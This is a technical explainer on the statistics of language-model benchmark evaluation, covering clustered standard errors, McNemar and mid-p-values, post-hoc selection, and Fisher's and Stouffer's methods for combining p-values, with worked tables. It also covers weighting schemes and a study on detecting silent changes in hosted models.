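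Evaluators often run small benchmarks several times because a model's answers vary, but repeated answers to the same question should not be counted as separate items. Suppose the developer in the earlier example ran the 200 items ten times and got identical answers each time. Counting these as 2,000 items would give 100 losses and 20 gains, and the p-value would fall from 0.019 to less than one in a trillion without any new evidence. Kübler and colleagues recommend averaging the runs for each item and applying the permutation test to the averages.

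Repeating runs still has some value because it reduces the noise in each item's score. In an example by Miller where item difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per item reduce the variance of a model's score by one-third, and four runs reduce it by half. Further runs can't bring the reduction above two-thirds because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

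### Related questions

All the tests so far treat items as independent. But a reading benchmark may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. For every pair of questions about the same passage, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds the product to the ordinary variance calculation. The standard error grows if scores within a passage tend to be high or low together.

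Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading benchmark RACE-H. An evaluator who used the ordinary standard error on DROP to test a single model at the 5% level would have a false alarm rate of about 30%. When comparing two models, the evaluator should calculate the clustered standard error from the differences between their scores on each question. A permutation test can account for the same clustering by reversing the signs of all the differences for a passage together.

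Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school maths problems from templates. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, resampling whole code repositories never worked when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because there was only one to resample.

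Qiu instead estimates the correlation between related problems from earlier results. If each source contributes V problems and the correlation within a source is ρ, the variance increases by a factor of about 1 + (V − 1)ρ. On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so with ten variants per template the factor is 7.7. The 100 problems therefore provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Widening the intervals accordingly brought their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs.

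Paraphrases of a question also form a cluster, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles both paired and clustered data.

### When only a few p-values are possible

With four flips, the exact McNemar test has only five possible p-values: 1/16, 5/16, 11/16, 15/16 and 1. None is below 0.05, so the test can never reject at that level. If the null hypothesis is true, the average p-value is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for a uniform distribution. With 12 flips, the average is 0.58, and the highest possible p-value below 0.05 is 0.019.

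Such p-values are valid, but they make a combined test conservative. If two independent benchmarks have four flips each and all eight are losses, Fisher's method combines the two p-values of 1/16 into 0.026. The actual probability of eight losses is 1/256, or 0.004, so the method overstates the p-value more than sixfold. The problem shrinks as flips become more common. Kübler and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 items with flips on 10% of them, and found that Fisher's method was only slightly conservative, though more so in larger suites.

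*On the Incorrect Use of Carlisle's Method for Dichotomous Variables* (Tausk, 2022) points out that Stouffer's method has a worse problem with p-values of exactly 1. The corresponding z-score is minus infinity, so the combined p-value is also 1, whatever the other results. In a test for losses, one benchmark on which the new model has no losses is enough to cause this.

A mid-p-value reduces both problems by counting only half the probability of the observed result. For ten losses in 12 flips, the exact p-value is 0.019, which includes the 0.016 probability of exactly ten losses. Subtracting half of 0.016 gives a mid-p-value of 0.011. If there are no flips, the mid-p-value is 0.5, which gives a z-score of 0 in Stouffer's method. Under the null hypothesis, mid-p-values average exactly 0.5.

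However, a mid-p-value is not strictly valid, as *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes. With four flips, four losses have a mid-p-value of 1/32, or 0.031, but occur by chance one time in 16, so an evaluator who rejects at 0.05 would have a false alarm rate of 6.25%.

In practice, the mid-p test's false alarm rate may rarely exceed the nominal level. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake calculated false alarm rates for two-sided McNemar tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test averaged 2.0% and the mid-p test 3.5%, and the mid-p test never exceeded 5%. The normal approximation averaged 4.3% but exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by much. They recommend the mid-p test over the exact test.

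That evidence is about single tests. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, prove bounds that let an analyst combine independent mid-p-values without exceeding the stated false alarm rate. They tested this on records from a computer network of about 18,000 machines, four of which testers had used for a simulated attack. When they ranked the machines by suspicion, Fisher's method with ordinary p-values put the best-connected of the four in a tie for 8,118th, while mid-p-values with one of the bounds put it second. The other three ranked between 384th and 1,079th with the same bound. For a small suite, the bounds can be too loose to help. In the example with eight losses, the simplest bound gives 0.087, higher than the 0.026 from ordinary p-values.

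Simulation is often a better solution. For each benchmark, the evaluator draws a random number of losses from the binomial distribution with that benchmark's number of flips and probability one-half, then calculates the combined statistic across benchmarks. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces a statistic as extreme as the real one. Tausk recommends this approach for discrete p-values in general. The evaluator should again count the real result as one of the draws, so that the p-value cannot be zero.

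### Subtracting a p-value from 1

An evaluator who has tested whether a model is worse may also want a p-value for whether it is better. Subtracting the first p-value from 1 works for continuous data but not for discrete data, because both p-values should include the probability of the observed result, and subtraction leaves it out of the second. Suppose a benchmark has four flips and all of them are gains. The p-value for losses is 1, so subtraction gives 0, but the correct p-value for gains is 1/16. Subtraction does work for mid-p-values, because the mid-p-values for the two directions always add up to 1.

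Tausk found this error in accusations of medical fraud. In 2017, J. B. Carlisle proposed screening randomised trials by comparing the groups' characteristics before treatment and combining the p-values. A combined p-value very close to 1 means that the groups are suspiciously similar, and subtracting it from 1 gives a p-value for excessive similarity. Carlisle used only continuous variables, such as age, but others applied the method to yes-or-no variables. Tausk calculates that, for two groups of 100 patients and a characteristic that 5% of patients have, subtracting the exact p-value from 1 produces a false alarm about 38% of the time, even at very small significance levels.

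Combining many such p-values makes the error worse. One critic looked at 22 variables in a published study and suggested that the odds against the groups being so similar might be trillions or quadrillions to one. Tausk recalculated each p-value in the opposite direction, including the observed result, and simulated the combined distribution. He got a probability of about 1 in 489 for the same variables, and about 1 in 13 after adding the study's continuous variables and allowing for the overlap between five of the original ones.

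### Choosing after seeing the results

A correct formula still gives an invalid p-value if the evaluator uses the results to choose which analysis to report. Suppose a developer tries five prompts on a benchmark and reports the best result. If the null hypothesis is true and the five tests are independent, the reported result will be significant at the 5% level 23% of the time. If the developer does this on each of six independent benchmarks, Fisher's method will reject a true global null more than 80% of the time.

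Tries on the same items give correlated results, which usually lowers the chance of a false positive but doesn't remove the problem. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests was significant 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests. Bonferroni's correction reduced the 19% to 4%. A developer who tries several prompts can apply the same correction, counting unreported tries too, before combining the result with p-values from other benchmarks. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and testing it on another is also valid.

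Researchers can choose more than the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a study of data labelled by language models in which choosing the model and prompt adversarially could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. The paper's own simulations show that adding items does not reduce the variation due to the choice of prompt, judge model and temperature (which controls how random the answers are). A p-value from one setup is therefore weak evidence that the result would hold in another, even if nobody chose the setup to get a particular result.

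Stopping when the result looks good has a similar effect. If an evaluator tests at the 5% level halfway through a benchmark and continues only if the result is not significant, the false alarm rate is about 8%. The rate rises with each additional look and would approach 100% if the evaluator could add items forever. The evaluator should fix the number of items in advance or use a test designed for repeated looks.

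Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data doubles its false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The effect on a combined test is much larger, because every p-value is then below 0.5 and every z-score is positive. With six independent benchmarks, Stouffer's method would reject a true global null about two-thirds of the time. Ackerman and colleagues therefore use two-sided tests by default in their software. They advise using one-sided tests only if the user has ranked the models by expected quality before looking at the scores, for example by parameter count.

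## Fisher's method

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and calculates how often chance alone would make the product that small. If two benchmarks both have p-values of 0.20, the product is 0.04. This is not a valid p-value, because many other pairs, such as 0.05 and 0.80 or 0.10 and 0.40, have a product that small. If both null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the product is 0.04 or less about 17% of the time, so the combined p-value is 0.17.

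### Deriving the distribution

To find this probability for any number of benchmarks, Fisher took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For k benchmarks with p-values p₁ to pₖ, his statistic is

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

Smaller p-values make X larger. Consider one benchmark first. If its null hypothesis is true and its p-value is continuous, the chance of a p-value of c or less is c. Since −2 ln p is at least x exactly when p is at most e^(−x/2),

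P(−2 ln p ≥ x) = P(p ≤ e^(−x/2)) = e^(−x/2)

This is the upper tail of the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. A chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so each benchmark adds the equivalent of two such squares to X. With k independent benchmarks, X therefore follows the chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom under the global null.

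Brainder's *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values* (2012) shows that the factor of 2 only rescales the distribution of −ln p to match a standard chi-squared table. Cousins notes that the method is based on the product of the p-values, and that the chi-squared distribution is only a way to do the calculation.

The combined p-value is exact if the p-values are continuous and independent. Discrete p-values make it too large, as in the earlier McNemar examples. Positive dependence between benchmarks usually makes it too small. Brown's correction approximately accounts for this dependence by adjusting the chi-squared distribution.

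### Calculating the p-value by hand

Because the number of degrees of freedom is always even, the tail probability has a simple formula. Let w be the product of the p-values and let L = −ln w, which is half of X. Then

combined p-value = w × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The formula comes from treating each −ln p as a random waiting time between events, with an average of 1. The k waiting times add up to more than L if fewer than k events happen by time L. The number of events by time L follows a Poisson distribution with mean L, so the probability of exactly j events is e^(−L) × L^j/j!. Adding these probabilities for j from 0 to k − 1 gives the formula, since e^(−L) equals w.

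The table shows Fisher's method applied to two suites of four benchmarks each. The p-values in the first column come from the example in the documentation for *combine_pvalues* in the Python library SciPy, and those in the second column from the earlier example with one strong result.

| Step | Evidence spread out | One strong result |
|---|---|---|
| p-values | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.001, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 |
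| Product, w | 0.000030 | 0.000048 |
| L = −ln w | 10.41 | 9.94 |
| Fisher's statistic, X = 2L | 20.83 | 19.89 |
| 1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 | 253.9 | 224.3 |
| Combined p-value | 0.0076 | 0.011 |

Fisher's method gives the two suites similar combined p-values, while Stouffer's method gives 0.003 for the first and 0.025 for the second. The second suite's Fisher result depends much more on a single benchmark. Without each suite's smallest p-value, the combined p-value would be 0.043 for the first suite and 0.42 for the second.

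### How much each benchmark counts

In the second suite, the p-value of 0.001 contributes 13.8 of the 19.9 points in Fisher's statistic. A single p-value can be small enough to reject the global null whatever the other results are. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023) gives the formula for this limit, which at the 0.05 level is 0.0087 for two benchmarks, 0.00043 for four and 0.00000015 for ten. These limits assume that every other p-value is 1. If the other three p-values in a suite of four are 0.5, a p-value of 0.0034 is enough. An error in one benchmark, such as a standard error calculated as if related questions were independent, can therefore decide the result for the whole suite.

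If the null hypothesis is true, −2 ln p averages 2. A p-value contributes 2 when it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust* (2021) cites an observation from 1991 that any p-value below this point moves the combined result towards significance. According to Dewey (2024), in *Comparison of methods in the metap package*, if every test has the same p-value, the combined p-value approaches 0 as the number of tests grows if the shared value is below 1/e, and does not become significant if it is above.

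Fisher's method is a poor way to detect a small improvement that is spread evenly over a suite. Ten benchmarks with p-values of 0.30 each have a combined p-value of 0.24, and it would take about 70 such benchmarks to get below 0.05, whereas ten are enough with Stouffer's method. Ten benchmarks with p-values of 0.40 each have a combined p-value of 0.57 by Fisher's method, even though the model did better than the reference value on all ten.

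Large p-values do little to cancel small ones. A result exactly at the reference value has a p-value of 0.5 and adds 1.4 to X, while a result far on the wrong side adds almost nothing. That difference is small compared with the 13.8 added by a p-value of 0.001. In Dewey's example of four p-values, 0.001, 0.001, 0.999 and 0.999, Stouffer's method gives 0.5 because the z-scores cancel, but Fisher's gives 0.00055. If some of the benchmarks take X past the threshold for the full suite, no result on the others can lower it.

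Large p-values on some benchmarks can hide moderate evidence from others, because every benchmark adds 2 degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold for significance. Three p-values of 0.05 combine into 0.006, but adding three benchmarks with p-values of 0.90 raises the combined p-value to 0.098. Zaykin, Zhivotovsky and colleagues (2002), in *Truncated product method for combining p-values*, propose multiplying only the p-values at or below a chosen cutoff, such as 0.05. This product has a different null distribution from Fisher's statistic, so an evaluator can't delete the large p-values and use Fisher's formula on the rest.

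### When Fisher's method is the best choice

Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, proved that no combination rule is best in general. He required only that a rule which rejects the null for one set of p-values also rejects it if any of them gets smaller. Fisher's method meets this requirement, as do many other rules. Birnbaum showed that when the p-values are independent and more likely to be small than large if the null is false, each of these rules is the most powerful against some alternative. Each is therefore admissible, meaning that no other test with the same false alarm rate is at least as powerful against every alternative and more powerful against some.

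Birnbaum's second requirement is stricter. Owen (2009), in *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited*, explains that it applies when the test statistics come from a family of distributions that includes the normal. If two sets of test statistics both fail to reject, any weighted average of the two sets must also fail to reject. Suppose a rule rejects the global null only if both of two p-values are at most 0.22, which has a false alarm rate of 5%. It does not reject for z-scores of 4 and 0, or for 0 and 4, but it does reject for their average, 2 and 2. The rule is therefore inadmissible, while Fisher's method passes. (The all-must-pass test also depends on the largest p-value, but it tests a different null hypothesis, so this is no argument against it.)

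Heard and Rubin-Delanchy identify an alternative against which Fisher's method is the most powerful test. Under this alternative, the p-values are independent and all follow the same Beta(a, 1) distribution, which has density a × p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio is the joint density of the observed p-values under this alternative divided by their joint density under the global null. For k benchmarks it equals aᵏ × w^(a−1), which depends on the data only through the product w and grows as w shrinks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, rejecting when w is small is therefore the most powerful test. This is true for every a between 0 and 1, so the evaluator does not need to know a.

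If a is 0.5, for example, a p-value is 0.05 or less 22% of the time and 0.0001 or less 1% of the time. A normal test statistic with the same 22% power at the 0.05 level would produce a p-value of 0.0001 or less only about 0.2% of the time. Fisher's method suits data in which extreme results are relatively common. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy give the example of exponential waiting times that are longer than the null hypothesis predicts. For approximately normal data, they recommend Stouffer's method or a close relative as an informal rule of thumb. Most benchmark scores are averages over many items, so this result favours Fisher's method less often than one might expect.

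A third argument for Fisher's method is that, in large samples, no other combination rule makes the combined p-value shrink at a faster rate, as Ramon Littell and Leroy Folks proved in the early 1970s. When there is a real difference on a benchmark, its p-value shrinks roughly like e^(−cn/2), where n is the number of items and c measures how quickly evidence builds up. Fisher's statistic X then grows like the sum of c × n over the benchmarks. By the closed formula, the combined p-value is e^(−X/2) times a polynomial in X. The exponential shrinks much faster than the polynomial grows, so that sum sets the rate at which the combined p-value shrinks.

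Their theorem requires independent tests, a fixed number of benchmarks, and item counts that grow in fixed proportion to one another. It also assumes a real difference on every benchmark, but *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022) extends the result to suites where some benchmarks have no real difference. Several other rules are equally efficient by this standard. More importantly, the theorem compares how many items different rules need as the significance level approaches zero, so it may be of little use for judging a test at the 0.05 level on a few hundred items. Cousins quotes a 1985 warning that the result does not apply to finite samples.

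In simulations, Fang and colleagues combined between 10 and 80 two-sided p-values, of which 10% to 70% came from real effects. Fisher's method was the most powerful when more than half of the effects were real. When fewer than 30% were, it was clearly weaker than modified versions that concentrate on the smallest p-values. Dewey, drawing on a 2004 simulation study by T. M. Loughin, prefers Fisher's method when the evidence is in a few of the tests and Stouffer's when it is more evenly spread. These findings are compatible because Fisher's method relies on the smallest p-values more than Stouffer's does, but less than rules that use only those values. Fisher's method makes most sense when the evaluator expects a real difference to be large on some benchmarks in a suite and small or absent on others, but not confined to one or two out of many.

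### Why evaluators seldom weight it

An evaluator may want a large benchmark to count for more than a small one. In 1955, I. J. Good proposed raising each p-value to the power of its weight before multiplying them together. For two benchmarks with weights of 2 and 1, the weighted product is Q = p₁² × p₂, and the combined p-value is 2√Q − Q. If the p-values are 0.05 and 0.30, this gives 0.054. Swapping the weights gives 0.13, and the unweighted method gives 0.078.

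Good's formula is harder to use with more benchmarks because it divides by the differences between the weights, so it fails if any two are equal. It also loses the large-sample efficiency of the unweighted method. H. O. Lancaster's 1961 alternative converts each p-value to a chi-squared value, using more degrees of freedom for benchmarks that should count for more. The sum still has a chi-squared distribution, and *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* reports that weighting by sample size gives Lancaster's method power similar to that of a weighted Stouffer test.

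Even Lancaster wrote that adding weighted normal variables is usually simpler. There is also no agreed way to choose the weights for Fisher's method, and *Federated epidemic surveillance* describes the best scheme as uncertain. Evaluators should check that their software applies the weights, because SciPy uses them only for Stouffer's method, and its default is Fisher's.

### Two-sided p-values

Two-sided p-values ignore direction, so opposite effects add up in Fisher's method. Dewey's four p-values could come from a model that is much better than the reference value on two benchmarks and much worse on two others. The two-sided p-values are then all 0.002, and Fisher's method combines them into about 0.00000005, even though the improvements and declines are equally strong.

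One-sided p-values do not fully solve the problem. In this example, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.00055 both when testing for improvement and when testing for decline. Both rejections are justified because the model is better on at least one benchmark and worse on at least one other, so reporting only the improvement would be misleading.

If the evaluator expects most differences to have the same sign but does not know which sign, Owen recommends a test that Karl Pearson proposed in 1934. The evaluator applies Fisher's method once to the p-values for improvement and once to those for decline, then doubles the smaller combined p-value. The doubling is only very slightly conservative, with an actual false alarm rate of at least 0.9975% at a nominal level of 1%.

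Suppose three benchmarks each have a one-sided p-value of 0.05 for improvement. Pearson's test gives a combined p-value of 0.013, while Fisher's method with two-sided p-values gives 0.032. If one of the three results is equally strong in the opposite direction, Pearson's test gives 0.12, but Fisher's method with two-sided p-values still gives 0.032. SciPy's "pearson" option uses a different rule, which sums the logarithms of 1 − p.

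### Detecting a change in a model

Developers who use a language model through an online service may want to test whether it has changed, because the provider can replace or modify it without telling them. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, tested whether simple features of a model's writing reveal such a change. They had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features of each text. They then compared two collections of texts on each feature using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives a p-value for the difference between whole distributions, not just their averages.

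To see how small a change they could detect, they mixed texts from two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They started with a collection from one model, replaced a fixed percentage of the texts at a time with texts from the other, and compared each collection with the next. They used Fisher's method to combine the p-values for word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They also applied a Bonferroni correction to all the available features. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each test detected the difference.

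| Test | 11,000 texts, 4% replaced | 11,000 texts, 3% replaced | 22,000 texts, 3% replaced | 22,000 texts, 2% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 97% | 100% | 84% |
| Sentiment | 64% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fisher, these three features | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Bonferroni, all features | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Fisher's method did better than sentiment or vocabulary alone but worse than word count alone, probably because the two weaker features diluted the strongest. A developer might not know in advance that word count was the best feature. But the Bonferroni correction did as well as Fisher's method here, without requiring anyone to select three features.

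The three features are probably not independent, although Dima and colleagues call them "arguably independent". They measured all three on the same texts, and a text's length can affect its sentiment score. Dependence could make Fisher's method raise too many false alarms. These comparisons cannot rule that out, because every pair of collections really did differ, so no alarm could be false. The detection limits may not apply to ordinary monitoring. Neighbouring collections seem to have shared most of their texts, which would explain why detection drops abruptly from 100% to 0%. A developer comparing two fresh samples would have to account for chance variation between them.

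## Stouffer's method and the choice of weights

Stouffer's method converts each one-sided p-value to a z-score and adds up the z-scores. If the null hypothesis is true on a benchmark, its z-score has a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variances of independent variables add up, so under the global null the sum of k independent z-scores is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of k. Dividing by √k brings the variance back to 1:

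Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

The combined p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable is at least as large as Z. If the z-scores are positively correlated, the variance of their sum is more than k, so this p-value is too small.

The table applies the method to the two suites from the previous section.

| Step | Evidence spread out | One strong result |
|---|---|---|
| p-values | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.001, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 |
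| z-scores | 1.28, 1.64, 2.05, 0.52 | 3.09, 0.84, 0.25, −0.25 |
| Sum | 5.50 | 3.93 |
| Z = sum / √4 | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| Stouffer's combined p-value | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Fisher's combined p-value | 0.0076 | 0.011 |

### Spread-out and concentrated evidence

Stouffer's method gives the smaller p-value for the first suite and Fisher's for the second. The reason is easier to see with just two benchmarks. Z-scores of 2 and 2 have the same sum as 4 and 0, so Stouffer's method gives a p-value of 0.0023 for both pairs. Fisher's method gives 0.0044 for the first pair and 0.0002 for the second, because a benchmark's contribution to Fisher's statistic grows faster than its z-score. Doubling a z-score from 2 to 4 raises the contribution from 7.6 to 20.7.

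Stouffer's method is therefore more sensitive than Fisher's to a small improvement across a whole suite. For the earlier example of ten benchmarks, each with a p-value of 0.30, it gives a combined p-value of 0.049, compared with 0.24 from Fisher's method. If every p-value is 0.40, the combined p-value falls below 0.05 once there are 43 benchmarks with Stouffer's method, but never does with Fisher's. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show that if the test statistics are normal and the true difference shifts each of them by the same amount, no test is more powerful than Stouffer's.

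Stouffer's method is just as sensitive to small biases. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, but a prompt format that suits it raises each z-score by 0.5 on average. On a single benchmark, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 13%. With ten benchmarks, Stouffer's method would have a false alarm rate of 47%.

Including benchmarks with no real difference also reduces the power of Stouffer's method. If four benchmarks each have an expected z-score of 1.5, the method has a power of 91% at the 0.05 level. Adding 12 benchmarks with no real difference lowers it to 44%. *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* reports simulations in which adding p-values from true nulls reduced the power of Stouffer's method rapidly, with or without weights, and that of Fisher's method more slowly.

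### Opposite results and p-values of 1

Because good and bad results offset each other, the combined p-value can be significant even when a model has seriously declined on one benchmark. Suppose a model has p-values for improvement of 0.006 on each of three benchmarks and 0.999 on a fourth. With equal weights, the combined p-value is 0.013, even though the fourth result is strong evidence that the model got worse on that benchmark. An evaluator who cares about declines on individual benchmarks has to test for them separately.

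Reversing the direction of every test reverses the sign of Z. With continuous p-values, the combined p-value for decline is therefore 1 minus the one for improvement, so Stouffer's method, unlike Fisher's, can never find both at once. Zaykin (2011), in *Optimally weighted Z-test is a powerful method for combining probabilities*, points out that this makes a two-sided test simple. The evaluator combines the one-sided p-values in either direction, then doubles the smaller of the combined p-value and 1 minus that value. For the first suite in the table, this gives 0.006.

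If the p-values are two-sided, the evaluator first halves each one and, if the effect was opposite to the direction being tested, subtracts the half from 1. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting models on moral reasoning and safety, uses a similar conversion to turn two-sided McNemar p-values into signed z-scores.

As in the earlier McNemar example, a p-value of exactly 1 has a z-score of minus infinity and forces the combined p-value to 1. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) notes that when p-values are extreme in both directions, the method requires adding plus infinity to minus infinity. Rounding can also produce infinite z-scores. A p-value of 0.9996 has a z-score of −3.4, but if software rounds the p-value to 1.000, the z-score becomes minus infinity.

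Starting from two-sided p-values avoids infinite z-scores in the exact McNemar test. With four flips, the possible z-scores are −1.53, −0.49, 0, 0.49 and 1.53. Their variance under the null is only 0.41, but Stouffer's method assumes a variance of 1, so it will usually be conservative.

### Deriving the best weights

In the weighted version, the evaluator multiplies each z-score by a chosen weight. This multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so the formula becomes

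Z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ) / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

Only the ratios between the weights matter. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the first suite, the combined p-value is 0.0096, as in the example in SciPy's documentation. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy misprint the variance of the weighted sum as the sum of the weights instead of the sum of their squares. An evaluator who copied this formula would get 0.000025 for the same p-values and weights.

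To find the weights that give the most power, suppose the true difference from the reference value on benchmark i is δᵢ and the standard error is sᵢ. Its z-score then has a mean of δᵢ/sᵢ and a variance of about 1. The combined Z also has a variance of about 1 whatever the weights are, so its power depends only on its mean:

(w₁δ₁/s₁ + … + wₖδₖ/sₖ) / √(w₁² + … + wₖ²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this mean is largest when each weight is proportional to δᵢ/sᵢ, the expected difference divided by its standard error. Zaykin credits the rule to a 1958 paper by Lipták.

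Evaluators rarely know the true differences, but assumptions about them can simplify the rule. If the true difference is the same on every benchmark, the best weights are proportional to 1/sᵢ. If the items also have the same variance σ² on every benchmark, then sᵢ = σ/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of items, and the best weights are proportional to √nᵢ. Equal weights are best if δᵢ/sᵢ is the same on every benchmark.

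Weighting z-scores by 1/sᵢ is equivalent to a standard meta-analysis that assumes one common difference. *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis* (2024) notes this equivalence for suitably chosen weights. The meta-analysis weights each difference by 1/sᵢ², but a z-score is already a difference divided by sᵢ, so its weight is only 1/sᵢ. *A comparison of missing data methods for hypothesis tests* mentions a proposal to weight z-scores by the inverse of the error variance, which divides by sᵢ one time too many and gives large benchmarks too much weight.

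### Testing the weights in simulations

Weighting z-scores by sample size instead of its square root affected a debate about whether weighted Z is better than Fisher's method. Whitlock (2005), in *Combining probability from independent tests*, drew samples of different sizes from one population and compared each combined p-value with the one from a t-test on all the data. He found that weighted Z had more power and precision than either Fisher's method or unweighted Z. Chen (2011), in *Is the weighted z-test the best method for combining probabilities*, found that Lancaster's weighted version of Fisher's method did better than weighted Z. According to Zaykin, both Whitlock and Chen had used the wrong weights.

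Zaykin repeated the comparison with the correct weights. He simulated eight studies, with sample sizes doubling from 10 to 1,280, and ran one-sided t-tests on normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean between 0 and 0.1. With 30,000 runs and a true mean of 0.05, weighted Z had a power of 80.7% at the 0.05 level, the same as a t-test on all the data. Lancaster's method had 80.6%, and a simpler weighted version of Fisher's had 77.4%.

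The formula for the mean of Z gives a power of about 65% in this setting with equal weights, 77% with weights proportional to sample size, and 81% with weights proportional to the square root of sample size. The square-root weights are the best choice, and a test using them could match the power of equal weights with about 36% fewer observations.

Zaykin also simulated studies with different true means, different standard deviations, or both. The table shows the power at the 0.05 level.

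| Test | Means differ | Standard deviations differ | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on all the data | 81.2% | 61.8% | 46.1% |
| Weighted Z, √n | 81.2% | 74.3% | 56.8% |
| Weighted Z, 1/standard error | 81.2% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| Weighted Z, true mean/standard error | 87.2% | 78.4% | 65.6% |
| Weighted Fisher, √n | 81.0% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

Zaykin recommends weighting by √n or 1/standard error in most situations. But every study in these simulations measured the same kind of quantity, and every real effect was in the same direction. He expects the weighted Fisher method to do well when effects vary widely between studies, as they may in a suite of unrelated benchmarks.

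### Why these weights may not suit different metrics

A common true difference makes no sense when one benchmark measures a pass rate and another measures minutes. If an evaluator weights by 1/standard error anyway, the combined p-value depends on the units, even though the individual p-values do not. In the three-benchmark suite from the first section, the combined p-value is 0.032 with the pass rate in percentage points and the time in minutes. Writing the pass rate as a fraction changes it to 0.005, and also recording the time in hours changes it to 0.003.

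Square-root weights don't have this problem, but they assume that the true difference is the same number of standard deviations on every benchmark. There is little reason to expect this of a pass rate, a judge's score and a completion time. In this suite, the judge benchmark has 12,000 of the 12,540 items, so it gets 96% of the total squared weight. The combined p-value rises from 0.003 with equal weights to 0.013. The number of items can also overstate how much information a benchmark provides. For example, Miller's clustered standard error implies that the 9,622 related questions in DROP provide only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

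The evaluator could instead state the difference expected on each benchmark, in its own unit, before running the tests. Suppose these are 5 percentage points, 0.2 judge points and 5 minutes. Dividing each by its standard error gives weights of 2.3, 12.2 and 2.0, which don't depend on the units, and the combined p-value is 0.011. The judge benchmark still dominates, because a difference of 0.2 would be very easy to detect with 12,000 answers. If the evaluator has no good basis for such expectations, equal weights are easier to defend, though the test loses some power.

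### Weights that reflect importance

An evaluator may want to give more weight to more important benchmarks. *WebCoderBench* (2026), for example, applies its own weights to 24 metrics of web applications written by models. Its z-scores measure how far a model is from the average model, so they are not converted p-values and their weighted sum is not a significance test. In Stouffer's method, any weights fixed in advance keep the false alarm rate at its stated level if the p-values are valid and independent.

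However, a weight on a z-score is not a weight on the difference in scores. Suppose one benchmark has 100 items and another has 900, with the same item variance, and the evaluator considers a percentage point equally important on both. The standard error is three times as large on the small benchmark, so a one-point difference there changes the z-score by only a third as much. To test the plain sum of the two differences, the evaluator must weight the z-scores 3 to 1 in favour of the small benchmark. If the true differences are equal, weights of 1 to 3 give the most power, and weights of 3 to 1 give only as much power as those would with 36% of the items.

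Importance weights suit an evaluator who cares about a particular total and can accept the loss of power. Weighting by precision gives the best chance of detecting a shared improvement.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Choosing weights after seeing the results makes the test invalid. For the suite with one strong result, an evaluator could get any combined p-value from 0.0007 to 0.60 by changing the weights. Someone who always picked the most favourable non-negative weights for four independent benchmarks would have a false alarm rate of about 27% instead of 5%. Zaykin likewise warns against estimating the expected differences from the data that produced the p-values.

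Even weights based only on standard errors can depend on the results. When pass rates are above 50%, a higher pass rate has a smaller estimated standard error, so a benchmark gets more weight if the model happened to do well on it. Dowding and Haufe (2017), in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, simulated an extreme case in which the size of an effect was perfectly correlated with its standard error. Weighting the effects by their inverse variance greatly increased false alarms, while equal weighting did not. Evaluators can avoid this dependence on the results by calculating the weights from the reference values or from earlier data.

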